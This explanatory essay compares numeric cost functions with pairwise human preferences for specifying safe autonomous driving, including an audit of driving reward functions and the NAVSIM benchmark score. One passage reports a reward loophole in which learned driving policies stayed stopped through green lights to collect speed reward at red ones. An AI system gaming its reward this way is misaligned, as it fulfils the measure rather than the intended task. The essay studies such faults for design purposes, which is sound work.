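# Pairwise human preferences and numeric cost functions as ways to specify safe driving

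## How a driving system is told what counts as safe

The designers of an autonomous vehicle have to decide in advance many things that a human driver decides on the spot, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how long to wait behind a tractor before overtaking. One way to do this is to write a cost function, a rule that scores behaviour, with lower scores being better, and build the vehicle to look for behaviour that scores low. Another is to show people two ways of driving through the same situation, ask which is safer, and have a learning algorithm infer from many such answers what those people care about. Psychologists have used such comparisons to measure attitudes since the 1920s, and engineers adopted them much later to train machines.

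Numeric costs and pairwise preferences both apply to a trajectory, meaning the path of a vehicle over time together with what happens around it. The surroundings matter because the same path can be harmless on an empty road and reckless next to a pedestrian. The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses among candidate trajectories. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a fairly typical recent planner. It takes the current plan, randomly perturbs the steering and acceleration to get many variants, simulates where each would take the car, and assigns each simulated trajectory a cost. The planner then averages the variants, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower costs, carries out only the first step of the result, and starts again a moment later.

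The cost in that planner is mostly a weighted sum of penalties for straying from the reference path, departing from the desired speed, steering sharply, risking a collision and so on. Each measured quantity in the sum is called a feature, and the number that multiplies it is its weight.

Some systems use a policy, which maps each situation to an action, instead of searching afresh at every moment. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy in advance, usually by trying actions in simulation and shifting the policy towards those that earn more reward. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms used in neighbouring fields. The total that reinforcement learning researchers call the return of a trajectory is called utility in decision theory and, when multiplied by minus one, cost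 in control engineering.

### A car behind a cyclist

A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Its planner has three candidate manoeuvres. WAIT stays behind the cyclist and loses 30 seconds. CROSS passes with 1.5 m of clearance, but loses 2 seconds and puts the car over the centre line for 4 seconds. SQUEEZE passes at once inside the lane with 0.6 m of clearance, 0.9 m less than CROSS.

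Suppose an engineer charges 0.1 per second of delay, 5 per metre of missing clearance and 0.5 per second over the line.

| Trajectory | Delay | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 30 s | 0 m | 0 s | 3.0 |
| CROSS | 2 s | 0 m | 4 s | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 |
| SQUEEZE | 0 s | 0.9 m | 0 s | 4.5 |

A planner that minimises this cost picks CROSS.

The 1.5 m comes from Rule 163 of the British *Highway Code*. Under the rule, as set out in the Department for Transport's *Alterations to The Highway Code* (2021), drivers should leave cyclists at least that much room at speeds of up to 30 mph, and should wait behind where they cannot. The government added the distance in January 2022, and the update log, which runs to October 2025, lists no change to it. Because the rule uses "should" rather than "must", passing closer is not in itself an offence, though a court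 may take it into account. CROSS can be lawful too, even over a double white line. Rule 129 permits a driver to cross one on a clear road to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less, according to Which?'s *New 2022 Highway Code changes* (2022).

SQUEEZE involves a closer pass than ordinary bad driving does. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) measured passes from a bicycle and found a mean clearance of 1.69 m. A third of drivers came within 1.52 m, and the closest pass left 0.88 m.

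The same policy will produce different trajectories in different traffic, so designers judge it by its expected score, the average over those trajectories weighted by their probability. Knox and colleagues write this as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where τ is a trajectory, G(τ) its score and J(π) the score of the policy π. For example, suppose a policy attempts CROSS at every cyclist, and in one encounter out of ten an oncoming car forces it to drop back after 2 seconds over the line and then wait the full 30 seconds. That failed attempt costs 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0, so the policy's expected cost is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.38, still less than the 3.0 of a policy that always waits. More than four attempts in nine would have to fail before waiting had the lower expected cost. The example has no feature for a head-on crash, which any real cost function would need. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers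 in Autonomous Driving* (2021) presents a method for overtakes that may go wrong halfway. It keeps the car's intrusion into the next lane as small as safe clearance permits, and can break off the manoeuvre when traffic comes the other way.

When the cost is a weighted sum, its average is simple to calculate. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) writes the value of a policy as the weights multiplied by the policy's expected features. In the cyclist example, a designer would therefore need only the mean delay, the mean missing clearance and the mean time over the line. But these means don't show how the missing clearance is distributed across passes. Ten passes that each fall 9 cm short of 1.5 m have the same total clearance cost as nine passes with full clearance and one at 60 cm, though probably no cyclist would consider the two sets equally safe.

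A designer who does not want to trade clearance against anything else can make it a constraint, a limit that every plan must meet. The planner then looks for the lowest-cost plan that violates no constraint, which *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) presents as the common approach. A minimum clearance of 1.5 m rules out SQUEEZE before the planner adds up any costs, so the weights affect only the choice between WAIT and CROSS.

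Learned policies are usually given a weaker limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) starts from the standard set-up, in which the algorithm maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost at or below a threshold. This limits the average cost but not the cost of any single trip. If the cost is missing clearance and the threshold is 0.1 m per encounter, a policy can pass one cyclist in nine too closely and still comply. Planners often approximate a constraint with a very large weight. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues apply a modest, adjustable penalty for collision risk and add a huge fixed one once the probability of collision passes 5 per cent.

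### Other weights, another order

Nothing in the example justified the three weights, and the ranking hangs on them.

| Delay, per s | Missing clearance, per m | Over the line, per s | WAIT | CROSS | SQUEEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | **2.2** | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | **3.0** | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | **1.8** |

Doubling the charge for the centre line makes WAIT the cheapest. Cutting the charge for clearance as well turns the original order upside down, and the planner now brushes past the cyclist at 0.6 m. Neither change looks outlandish on paper. The first switch needs even less than a doubling: with delay at 0.1, CROSS beats WAIT only while a second over the line costs less than 0.7. (Multiplying all three weights by ten would change nothing, since only their ratios affect the order.)

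Something similar happened in NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned trajectories in simulation. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes its score as the product of penalties for breaking driving rules, such as causing a collision or leaving the drivable area, and a weighted average in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5 and comfort has a weight of 2. Good progress can make up for poor comfort, but a zero on any active penalty makes the whole score zero. Driving in the oncoming lane had no effect on the first version of the score, but the second version includes it among the multiplying penalties. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car gets full marks for less than 2 m of oncoming travel within a second, half marks for less than 6 m, and zero for 6 m or more. So if the evaluator places CROSS's car in the oncoming lane and the car is doing more than about 13 mph, a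 manoeuvre that used to escape this penalty now scores zero. However, the corrected evaluator drops eligible penalties where the simulated human reference also scored zero on the same component, which in effect lets a human driver's conduct overrule the written rule.

Designers have mostly chosen the weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had trained driving policies how they arrived at their reward functions, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted weights or features until the car drove acceptably. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no intuitive guidelines for balancing safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. As early as 2004, Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well".

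Traffic law gives limited help in weighing clearance against delay. Rule 163 fixes a distance but does not specify how much delay a metre of clearance is worth. Penalties for breaking traffic law do not settle this either, because, as Knox and colleagues point out, they come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. The passenger and the cyclist also have reason to want different weights, since the passenger bears the delay and the cyclist bears the risk of too little clearance.

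Some designers weight objectives by order of importance. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) bases each objective's weight on its place in a hierarchy, an idea it takes from rulebooks, which are sets of driving rules ordered by priority. Choosing the order still requires judgement, since a car that puts progress last may never move. In the cyclist example, a delay weight of zero removes the penalty for WAIT. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let the passenger adjust the weights. Their system passes a remark such as "I am feeling dizzy" to a language model, which proposes new weights on a scale of one to ten and describes the change in plain words. The planner adopts them only once the passenger agrees. The passenger cannot change the large fixed penalty for collision risk, which is presumably right, but somebody else then has to choose it.

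### What to ask of people

People who cannot state the weights in a cost function may still be able to reveal them. A person can give a demonstration by driving through the situation as well as she can, or make a pairwise comparison by picking the better or safer of two trajectories. She can also rate a single trajectory, often from 1 to 10, or give it a safety label by marking it safe or unsafe.

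Of these four methods, demonstration takes a competent driver and some equipment, while the other three take only a viewer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores. Knox and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that people have trouble scoring trajectories consistently and that it is sometimes easy to judge one better than another.

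Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and safety labels also leave different things open. If someone demonstrates CROSS, a learning algorithm can infer that she thought it at least as good as WAIT and SQUEEZE, but not which of those two is worse. Comparing WAIT with SQUEEZE shows which is worse, but not by how much. If someone rates CROSS 8, WAIT 7 and SQUEEZE 2, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings, not the gaps between them, because people do not space their grades evenly. A safety label shows which trajectories a person considers acceptable, which comparisons cannot show. Two people may both rank the trajectories CROSS, WAIT, SQUEEZE from best to worst, but one may consider all three safe while the other would ban SQUEEZE.

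With a weighted cost function, each comparison gives an inequality on the weights. Given the delays and the 4 seconds over the line, preferring CROSS to WAIT implies that a second over the line adds less to the cost than seven seconds of delay. Preferring WAIT to SQUEEZE implies that a metre of missing clearance adds more than about 33 seconds of delay. A few answers like these rule out the third row of weights in the table above, without anyone having named a weight. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also expresses demonstrations and emergency stops as inequalities, assuming that people choose without error. People do make errors, and the usual way to allow for them is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one item to another depends on the difference between their hidden scores.

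Using a numeric cost function to specify safe driving assumes that the right weights, or some better formula, exist and are only hard to find. Can safety be expressed as a number at all? And where designers can't write that number down, can they derive it from other people's pairwise comparisons?

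## Explicit cost functions for driving: their case and their recorded failures

Anyone can work out by hand what a written cost function favours before a car has moved. The weights in the cyclist example were arbitrary, but any reader could see that and try others. A regulator, rival engineer or lawyer can do the same with a manufacturer's weights. Once the weights are set, a computer can score millions of trajectories without human review. For some cost functions, engineers can also prove properties that no realistic amount of test driving would establish.

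### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* why test driving is not enough to show that a car is safe. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. The three expected the public to accept machines only at a thousandth of that rate, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. Any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again. Smaller samples are weak evidence, since a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident.

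Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, but not to guard against everything that others might do. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, so requiring that guarantee would rule out driving there. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes.

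The simplest formula gives the gap that a car should keep to the one in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b_front. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at b_rear or harder. If the rear car starts at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

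or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 1 second, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² meanwhile, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m before it brakes, by which time it is doing 22 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The gap must be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops in 40.3 m and the gap shrinks to about 36 m.

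The right gap depends on how hard the rear driver and the front car can reasonably be expected to brake, and the formula takes both as inputs. If b_front is infinite, the formula assumes every vehicle ahead can stop instantly, the gap grows to 81.5 m and traffic stops flowing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that cautious values cover more of what can happen on a road but produce a car that obstructs others. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for robots and humans and for dry roads and ice. Someone must still judge what is reasonable, but the judgement is now expressed as a parameter that people can debate in metres per second squared.

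The formula also supports a proof that the rear car cannot run into the car in front if it meets two conditions. It must respond as described whenever the gap becomes dangerous, meaning smaller than d, and it must never set off from rest while the gap is dangerous. A gap has to become dangerous before it can close completely, and from that moment the braking either restores a safe gap or stops the rear car in time. The argument then restarts from the next safe moment, so it covers the whole drive. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_front or reverses.

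A second formula covers cars driving towards each other, which is the danger in CROSS. It adds the distances that both cars need to stop, and uses a higher braking rate for the car on the wrong side of the road. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the oncoming car brakes at 4 m/s² and the overtaking car at 6 m/s², they need about 143 m between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the rules for both situations as programs and formally verifies them.

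RSS is a constraint, so it rules out following at 40 m when the formula gives a minimum of 56.5 m, but it does not rank two trajectories that both keep a safe distance. To rank them, a planner or learning algorithm still needs a cost or reward function, and the published ones have a poor record.

### Eight checks on 19 papers

In April 2021 Knox and colleagues released an audit of the reward functions in 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, since only one of the ten had fully described the problem it was solving. Most of the audit's eight checks require only arithmetic or careful reading.

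| Check | Fault it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Reward for a manner of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee against harm | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A ranking of two trajectories that contradicts what people agree on | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Indifference point | Tolerance of more crash risk than people accept | 9 of 9 reward functions |
| Loopholes | Bad habits that the reward encourages | One, reported by its own designers |
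| Missing attributes | Outcomes that no term measures | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that charge for the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained car behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Gaps in the published account of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

A failure on any of the first four shows that something is wrong with the reward function. The other four only give a warning.

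Reward shaping means rewarding the learner for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, so that it gets some feedback long before it reaches a destination. Shaping terms in the 13 papers rewarded overtaking, or penalised changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or straying from the middle of the lane. One penalised having the turn signal on. Such hints can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes still applies when a pedestrian is behaving erratically at the kerb and the car ought to move over.

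Knox and colleagues distinguish such hints from costs that people care about, such as fuel. A correctly weighted fuel cost also discourages hard acceleration, but the policy will still accelerate hard to avoid a collision, because a collision is penalized far more heavily. A shaping reward measures nothing that anyone wants for its own sake, so a policy can earn more of it while driving worse. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping mentioned such a guarantee or separated its hints from its real objective. Telling hints from real objectives takes some judgement. For example, another paper rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is the law in some US states but only a hint in others.

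The audit found no spectacular loopholes, probably because designers who work by trial and error notice and patch them. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, later found one when they retrained Roach, a popular system that learns to drive in the simulator CARLA. Roach earns reward at every moment for matching the appropriate speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car stopped there gets the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are red most of the time, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs this behavior eventually disappeared, but the car still slowed down as it approached a green light.

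### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues chose two trajectories that people rank with little disagreement. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

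The reward function published with CARLA pays 1 point per metre of progress and, by the audit's account, deducts 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Wrecking the car therefore costs as much as stopping a fiftieth of a millimetre short. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway earns 501 points and parking earns none. Another reward function deducts 50 for a collision and the same 50 for running out of time. It also fines a stationary car every second for its lack of speed, so the crash comes out at about +175 and parking at about −3,711. (One of the seven was written for a racing video game, and the audit asks readers not to judge it by the standards of real roads.)

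The remaining two reward functions correctly ranked the crash below parking. But every trip carries some risk of a crash, so it also matters how large that risk must be before parking scores better than driving. The indifference point is the crash risk at which parking and driving score equally. The continuity axiom of utility theory, discussed in the next section, guarantees that this point exists.

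Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre driven, deducts P points for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. A policy that crashes once every D kilometres scores an average of D − P points from one crash to the next. Driving and staying parked therefore score the same when D equals P. If P is 100, a car that crashes every 101 km scores higher than one that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues reach the same place by way of whole trips. They look for the probability of success, p, at which

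G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the score of a trajectory. For a trip of L kilometres with the crash halfway, the three scores are 0, L and L/2 − P, and the equation gives p/(1 − p) = P/L − ½. The car completes that many trips for every crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash brings the distance to exactly P kilometres. If P is less than L/2, no probability solves the equation, because even a certain crash halfway beats parking.

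One of the two better reward functions came from a project on crossing intersections. It gives 1 point for getting across, deducts 10 for a collision and deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second limit scores −1. Crossing and sitting still have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successes per crash. Each crossing is only about 20 m long, so this is equivalent to one crash every 0.11 km.

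Lengthening the time limit raises the crash rate at which driving still scores better than sitting still, though the limit is not an obvious safety setting. The same project allowed 60 seconds, three times as long, when something blocked the car's view. Sitting still then scores −3, and if the other figures stay the same, the indifference point moves to one crash every 47 m, more than double the earlier crash rate.

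The other, written for driving through crowds, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. At the car's average speed, little more than walking pace, the penalty is about 2,300 points. That sounds severe, but waiting out the clock costs 120 points and even a good trip costs 31, and the indifference point is one crash every 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix misprints the crash score as −515.7, but the 1.02 km follows from the reward function itself.)

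This was the strictest of the nine. The audit estimated that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as acceptable under it. The estimate is rough, because Knox and colleagues multiplied the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to allow for alcohol and had to guess the route lengths in several papers. But even a hundredfold error would not close the gap.

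### Why the penalties stay low

The low penalties have a practical reason. A policy that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, say every half kilometre. If it earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, it loses a net 199 points per kilometre, while standing still scores zero. So the algorithm learns to stand still, gathers no more experience of driving, and never learns to drive well. With a penalty of 0.4, driving scores above zero from the start. But once the policy has improved to one crash every 50 km, a penalty of 0.4 barely lowers its score, which leaves little incentive to improve further.

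Knox and colleagues answer that designers should first decide the true penalty, based on the risk people would accept on a real road. Training can then start with a lower penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. The lower penalty is also a form of shaping, but it is temporary and does not change the final objective. Alternatively, training can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well. The answer is sensible, but they did not test it in their audit and left that to later research.

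Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the audit, dropped most of the shaping and rewarded the percentage of the route completed, up to 100 points per trip. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points earned while they last. A crash ends the trip and deducts 1 point. They deliberately kept this deduction small so that it would not discourage the learner from starting to drive. A crash halfway therefore scores 49, compared with 0 for parking. This reward function also fails the audit's second check, because any trip that covers more than 1 per cent of the route before crashing scores higher than parking.

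This design deters crashes because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. If future reward counts in full, a crash just after the start loses about 100 points and a crash within sight of the destination loses little more than 1. That is an absurd measure of how bad crashes are, but the design worked rather well for training a car. With small batches of experience, Roach's shaped reward still did better, with a driving score of 34 against 21 for the simple reward. With batches four times as large, the shaped reward left the car standing still on many routes and its score fell to 2, while the simple reward's score rose to 38. The final version of the new system had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.01, against 0.45 for Roach, although it had also trained on 30 times as much driving.

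A reward function can misrepresent what people want and still produce better driving than the alternatives, because during training the car has to move anyway and the reward mostly has to separate good trips from bad ones. How a trip scores against staying parked matters when a designer treats the score as a specification, for instance to decide whether a car is safe enough to deploy or should set off in a snowstorm.

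Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier reward with the opposite flaw. It penalised collisions and leaving the road but included nothing for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. The car learned to drive only because it was also imitating human drivers, and because the other vehicles in the simulator replayed recorded movements and would hit it if it stood still.

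### Composite scores

Several recent systems train on the score that the benchmark NAVSIM uses for grading. *NAVSIM* (2024) calls the first version the PDM Score, or PDMS, after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that chose among its own proposals in much the same way. The simulator follows a planned trajectory for four seconds while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. Written out, the score described earlier is

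PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC ("no at-fault collision") is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car comes too close in time to a collision, and C measures comfort.

The audit's checks can also be applied to PDMS. Suppose a car is at rest and could safely make at least 5 m of progress. If it stays put for four seconds, it normally gets full marks for everything except progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. Hitting a road user scores 0, so PDMS ranks standing still above a collision, a test that seven of the nine older reward functions failed. Its indifference point is less reassuring, because it rates standing still no better than moving off with a 42 per cent risk of a collision. A perfect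 drive scores 1, so a 7/12 chance of a perfect drive and a 5/12 chance of hitting a road user also average 0.58.

Because of the multiplication, a crash determines the score for its scene, but the benchmark then averages the scores from about 12,000 scenes. A planner that gains one percentage point of progress in every scene can crash in about 50 scenes that it used to drive perfectly and still have the same average score.

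The benchmark's designers built PDMS to rank planners, and some evidence supports that use. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their places if all the weights had been equal. It also reports that PDMS agreed better with scores from longer simulations, in which the planner can correct itself along the way, than the older measure did, which was distance from a human driver's path. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the first version ignored traffic lights and stop signs, and largely ignored what happened behind the car. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the second version also multiplies in a penalty for running traffic lights and adds lane keeping to the weighted average.

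A score has to meet a higher standard when it is used for training than when it is used for ranking. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses PDMS both to construct the reward and to evaluate the result. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates pairs of trajectories and trains a policy to favour the better one, as in learning from human comparisons, but a formula makes the choice instead of a person. The formula picks the winner by combining PDMS with closeness to a recorded human trajectory, and the loser is a similar trajectory with a low PDMS. The system scored 90.0 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers and 89.1 for the rule-based planner that PDMS is named after.

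*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) questions whether such scores stay valid once systems optimise them, and lists other systems that train on PDMS. One of them, Qwen-Drive, changes the weights for progress, time to collision and comfort from 5, 5 and 2 to 6, 4 and 2, and adds a reward for staying near the human driver's path. Ignoring that reward and assuming the same collision penalty, standing still now scores 6/12, and the crash risk tolerated in the gamble above rises from 42 to 50 per cent. However, the new weights do not look like a decision about crash risk.

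### Better numbers, or money

The faults the audit found are largely design faults that better numbers would fix. A higher crash penalty makes a crash score lower than staying parked, and a high enough one sets the indifference point at a lower crash rate than any human driver achieves. At 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of a million points, that means one crash per million kilometres. The faults were also discovered because the functions were explicit. A function learned from people's comparisons may have no readable formula, although designers can still run the same checks on its outputs.

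The harder part is deciding how large the penalty should be relative to those for delay, discomfort and broken rules. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money. A trajectory's score would be the change in expected profit, summed over everyone the trip affects, so nobody would need to invent weights. They were surprised at how many outcomes already have a price. Government agencies, for example, price small reductions in the risk of death using a value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020.

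Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours, or about one per 48 million km at their assumed 30 mph. At one death per accident and the official value of a life, the expected loss is roughly 24 cents per kilometre. If a passenger values a kilometre of travel at a dollar, and the score counts only that value and the expected loss from deaths, the two balance at one death per 11.6 million km. A car about four times as deadly as a human driver would therefore still be worth taking. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to value a life above the official figure or add a constraint.

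Money also does not determine what to measure. For their progress term, Knox and colleagues at first chose the share of the route completed, the quantity that *CaRL* later used. They then imagined two taxi services, one that always drops passengers exactly halfway and another that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both achieve the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather commute with the second. The value of being dropped partway depends on what the passenger meant to do on arrival. A passenger going to a pharmacy may want urgent medicine or a snack, and the car is unlikely to know which.

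## Why some notions of safety do not fit into one number

British law sets its safety standard for automated vehicles entirely in words. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", which the Secretary of State must judge with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

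In late 2026 these principles are still a draft, which the government published on 17 June in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft has ten principles, including that vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner" and "adapt driving to road and weather conditions". The minister, Simon Lightwood, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would come before it in 2027. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

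The consultation paper considers adding a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and decides against it. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, police collision records have gaps in some regions, and collision figures arrive only after a vehicle is on the road. These are problems of measurement, which more vehicles and better records would ease. People who doubt that safety fits into a number usually have something deeper in mind, and it can be any of five things:

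1. People recognise safe driving but cannot state what they recognise.
2. The quantity in the formula has no clear meaning in some situations.
3. Some harms take strict priority over others, or have no ranking against them at all.
4. The safety of a drive depends on the whole of it and is not a sum over moments.
5. An average cost misstates people's attitude to rare disasters.

Tacit knowledge and unclear quantities make the right number hard to find, but neither shows that there isn't one. The other three claims lead to proofs of impossibility, but each proof rules out only a particular kind of number, and some concern orderings that few people would want a car to follow.

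### Recognising a safe gap

A driver waiting to pull out of a side road can choose which gap in the traffic to take, but would struggle to say how long a gap she needs. The phrase "careful and competent" is similarly hard to define. According to the consultation paper, an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. Respondents instead listed behaviours such as smooth control and anticipating hazards. Members of the public did much the same in six workshops, and often found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on a human standard, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

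Safe driving could still follow a formula that drivers cannot state. Suppose the driver at the side road takes any gap longer than 5 seconds, or 6 in the rain. An observer who recorded enough of her choices could work out this rule even though she could not. Learning from people's judgements is an obvious way to capture such tacit knowledge, and this is probably the best reason to collect pairwise comparisons.

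It is harder to know when the remedy has worked. If the driver also checks whether the oncoming motorist has seen her, but the recordings omit this, the fitted rule will be wrong in a way she cannot identify. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a trajectory's score matches the interests of the people it affects.

### Time to collision with a flock of birds

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 30 m behind a lorry and closing at 5 m/s has 6 seconds. If a car doing 15 m/s approaches a flock of pigeons in the road, with the nearest bird 20 m away, the formula gives 1.3 seconds. A time that short would call for emergency braking if the obstacle were a lorry, but pigeons usually fly off, and braking hard may cause the car behind to crash into this one. Measuring to the middle of the flock gives a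 longer time but is no more useful for deciding whether to brake, and once the birds take off, the flock has no fixed edge to measure to.

Time to collision can also fail in ordinary traffic. If a car is 2 m behind a lorry on the motorway and travelling at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. This is one reason to base following distance on each vehicle's stopping distance, as the Mobileye formula does.

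A designer can always stipulate some definition, but it matters whether the defined quantity tracks the harm. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, suggests measuring the severity of a collision by the kinetic energy transferred. If whatever the car strikes picks up the car's speed of 15 m/s, a 300 g pigeon receives about 34 joules and a 70 kg pedestrian about 7,900. This measure separates the two cases without anyone having to define how many birds make a flock. It leaves out the danger from the car behind, but a designer can add a term for that. Wongpiromsarn also allows the measure of violation to be learned instead of given by a formula.

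Pairwise comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a viewer does not need to define time to collision to judge that braking gently for the pigeons was safer than swerving. However, a learned cost function that takes time to collision as an input will still receive a value of 1.3 seconds.

### Four requirements

Every driving plan is a gamble, because the same plan can end in different trajectories. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences among gambles amount to maximising the average of some number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles over them. Such a number exists if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms.

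| Axiom | What it requires of a driver | A driver who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two plans, she finds one better or both equally good | Cannot rank hitting a dog against hitting a parked car |
| Transitivity | If CROSS is at least as good as WAIT, and WAIT as SQUEEZE, then CROSS is at least as good as SQUEEZE | Sees no harm in any 5 cm loss of clearance, but does in the total |
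| Continuity | If arriving beats staying parked and staying parked beats crashing, some crash risk makes setting off exactly as good as staying parked | Accepts no risk of a crash, however small, for the sake of arriving |
| Independence | Her choice between two plans stays the same if both gain an equal chance of the same third outcome | Values removing the last bit of risk more than an equal cut in a larger risk |

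The number is then fixed except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The crash risk in the continuity row is the indifference point from the audit of reward functions.

Completeness and transitivity are conditions on the ordering itself and do not involve risk. The Stanford entry explains that if there are finitely many options, any ordering that meets these two conditions can be represented by numbers. Anyone can rank the options from best to worst and number them in that order, giving tied options the same number. A planner that considers 500 candidate trajectories can therefore assign them costs that match any complete and transitive ordering.

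A cost function can represent only complete preferences, in which any two outcomes are either ranked or equally bad. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as two rules that a designer may leave unranked. A driver who cannot say whether hitting a dog or a parked car is worse might think them equally bad, and equal costs would then describe her view. But suppose the parked car already has a dented door, so that hitting it does slightly less damage. If she thought hitting the dog and hitting the intact car were equally bad, she should now think hitting the dented car is less bad than hitting the dog. If she still cannot say which is worse, no cost function fits her view, because hitting the dented car would need a lower cost than hitting the intact one, while both would need the same cost as hitting the dog.

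A car has to do something even when people have not ranked its options. Many economists treat preferences as a description of choices, and on that view people rank every pair of options, because they cannot avoid choosing. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, and a driver can choose without having made such a judgement. According to the Stanford entry, most decision theorists require only that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without breaking the other requirements. A cost function fills such gaps. It can match every ranking that people hold, but it also contains rankings that nobody holds, and a reader of the function cannot tell which are which.

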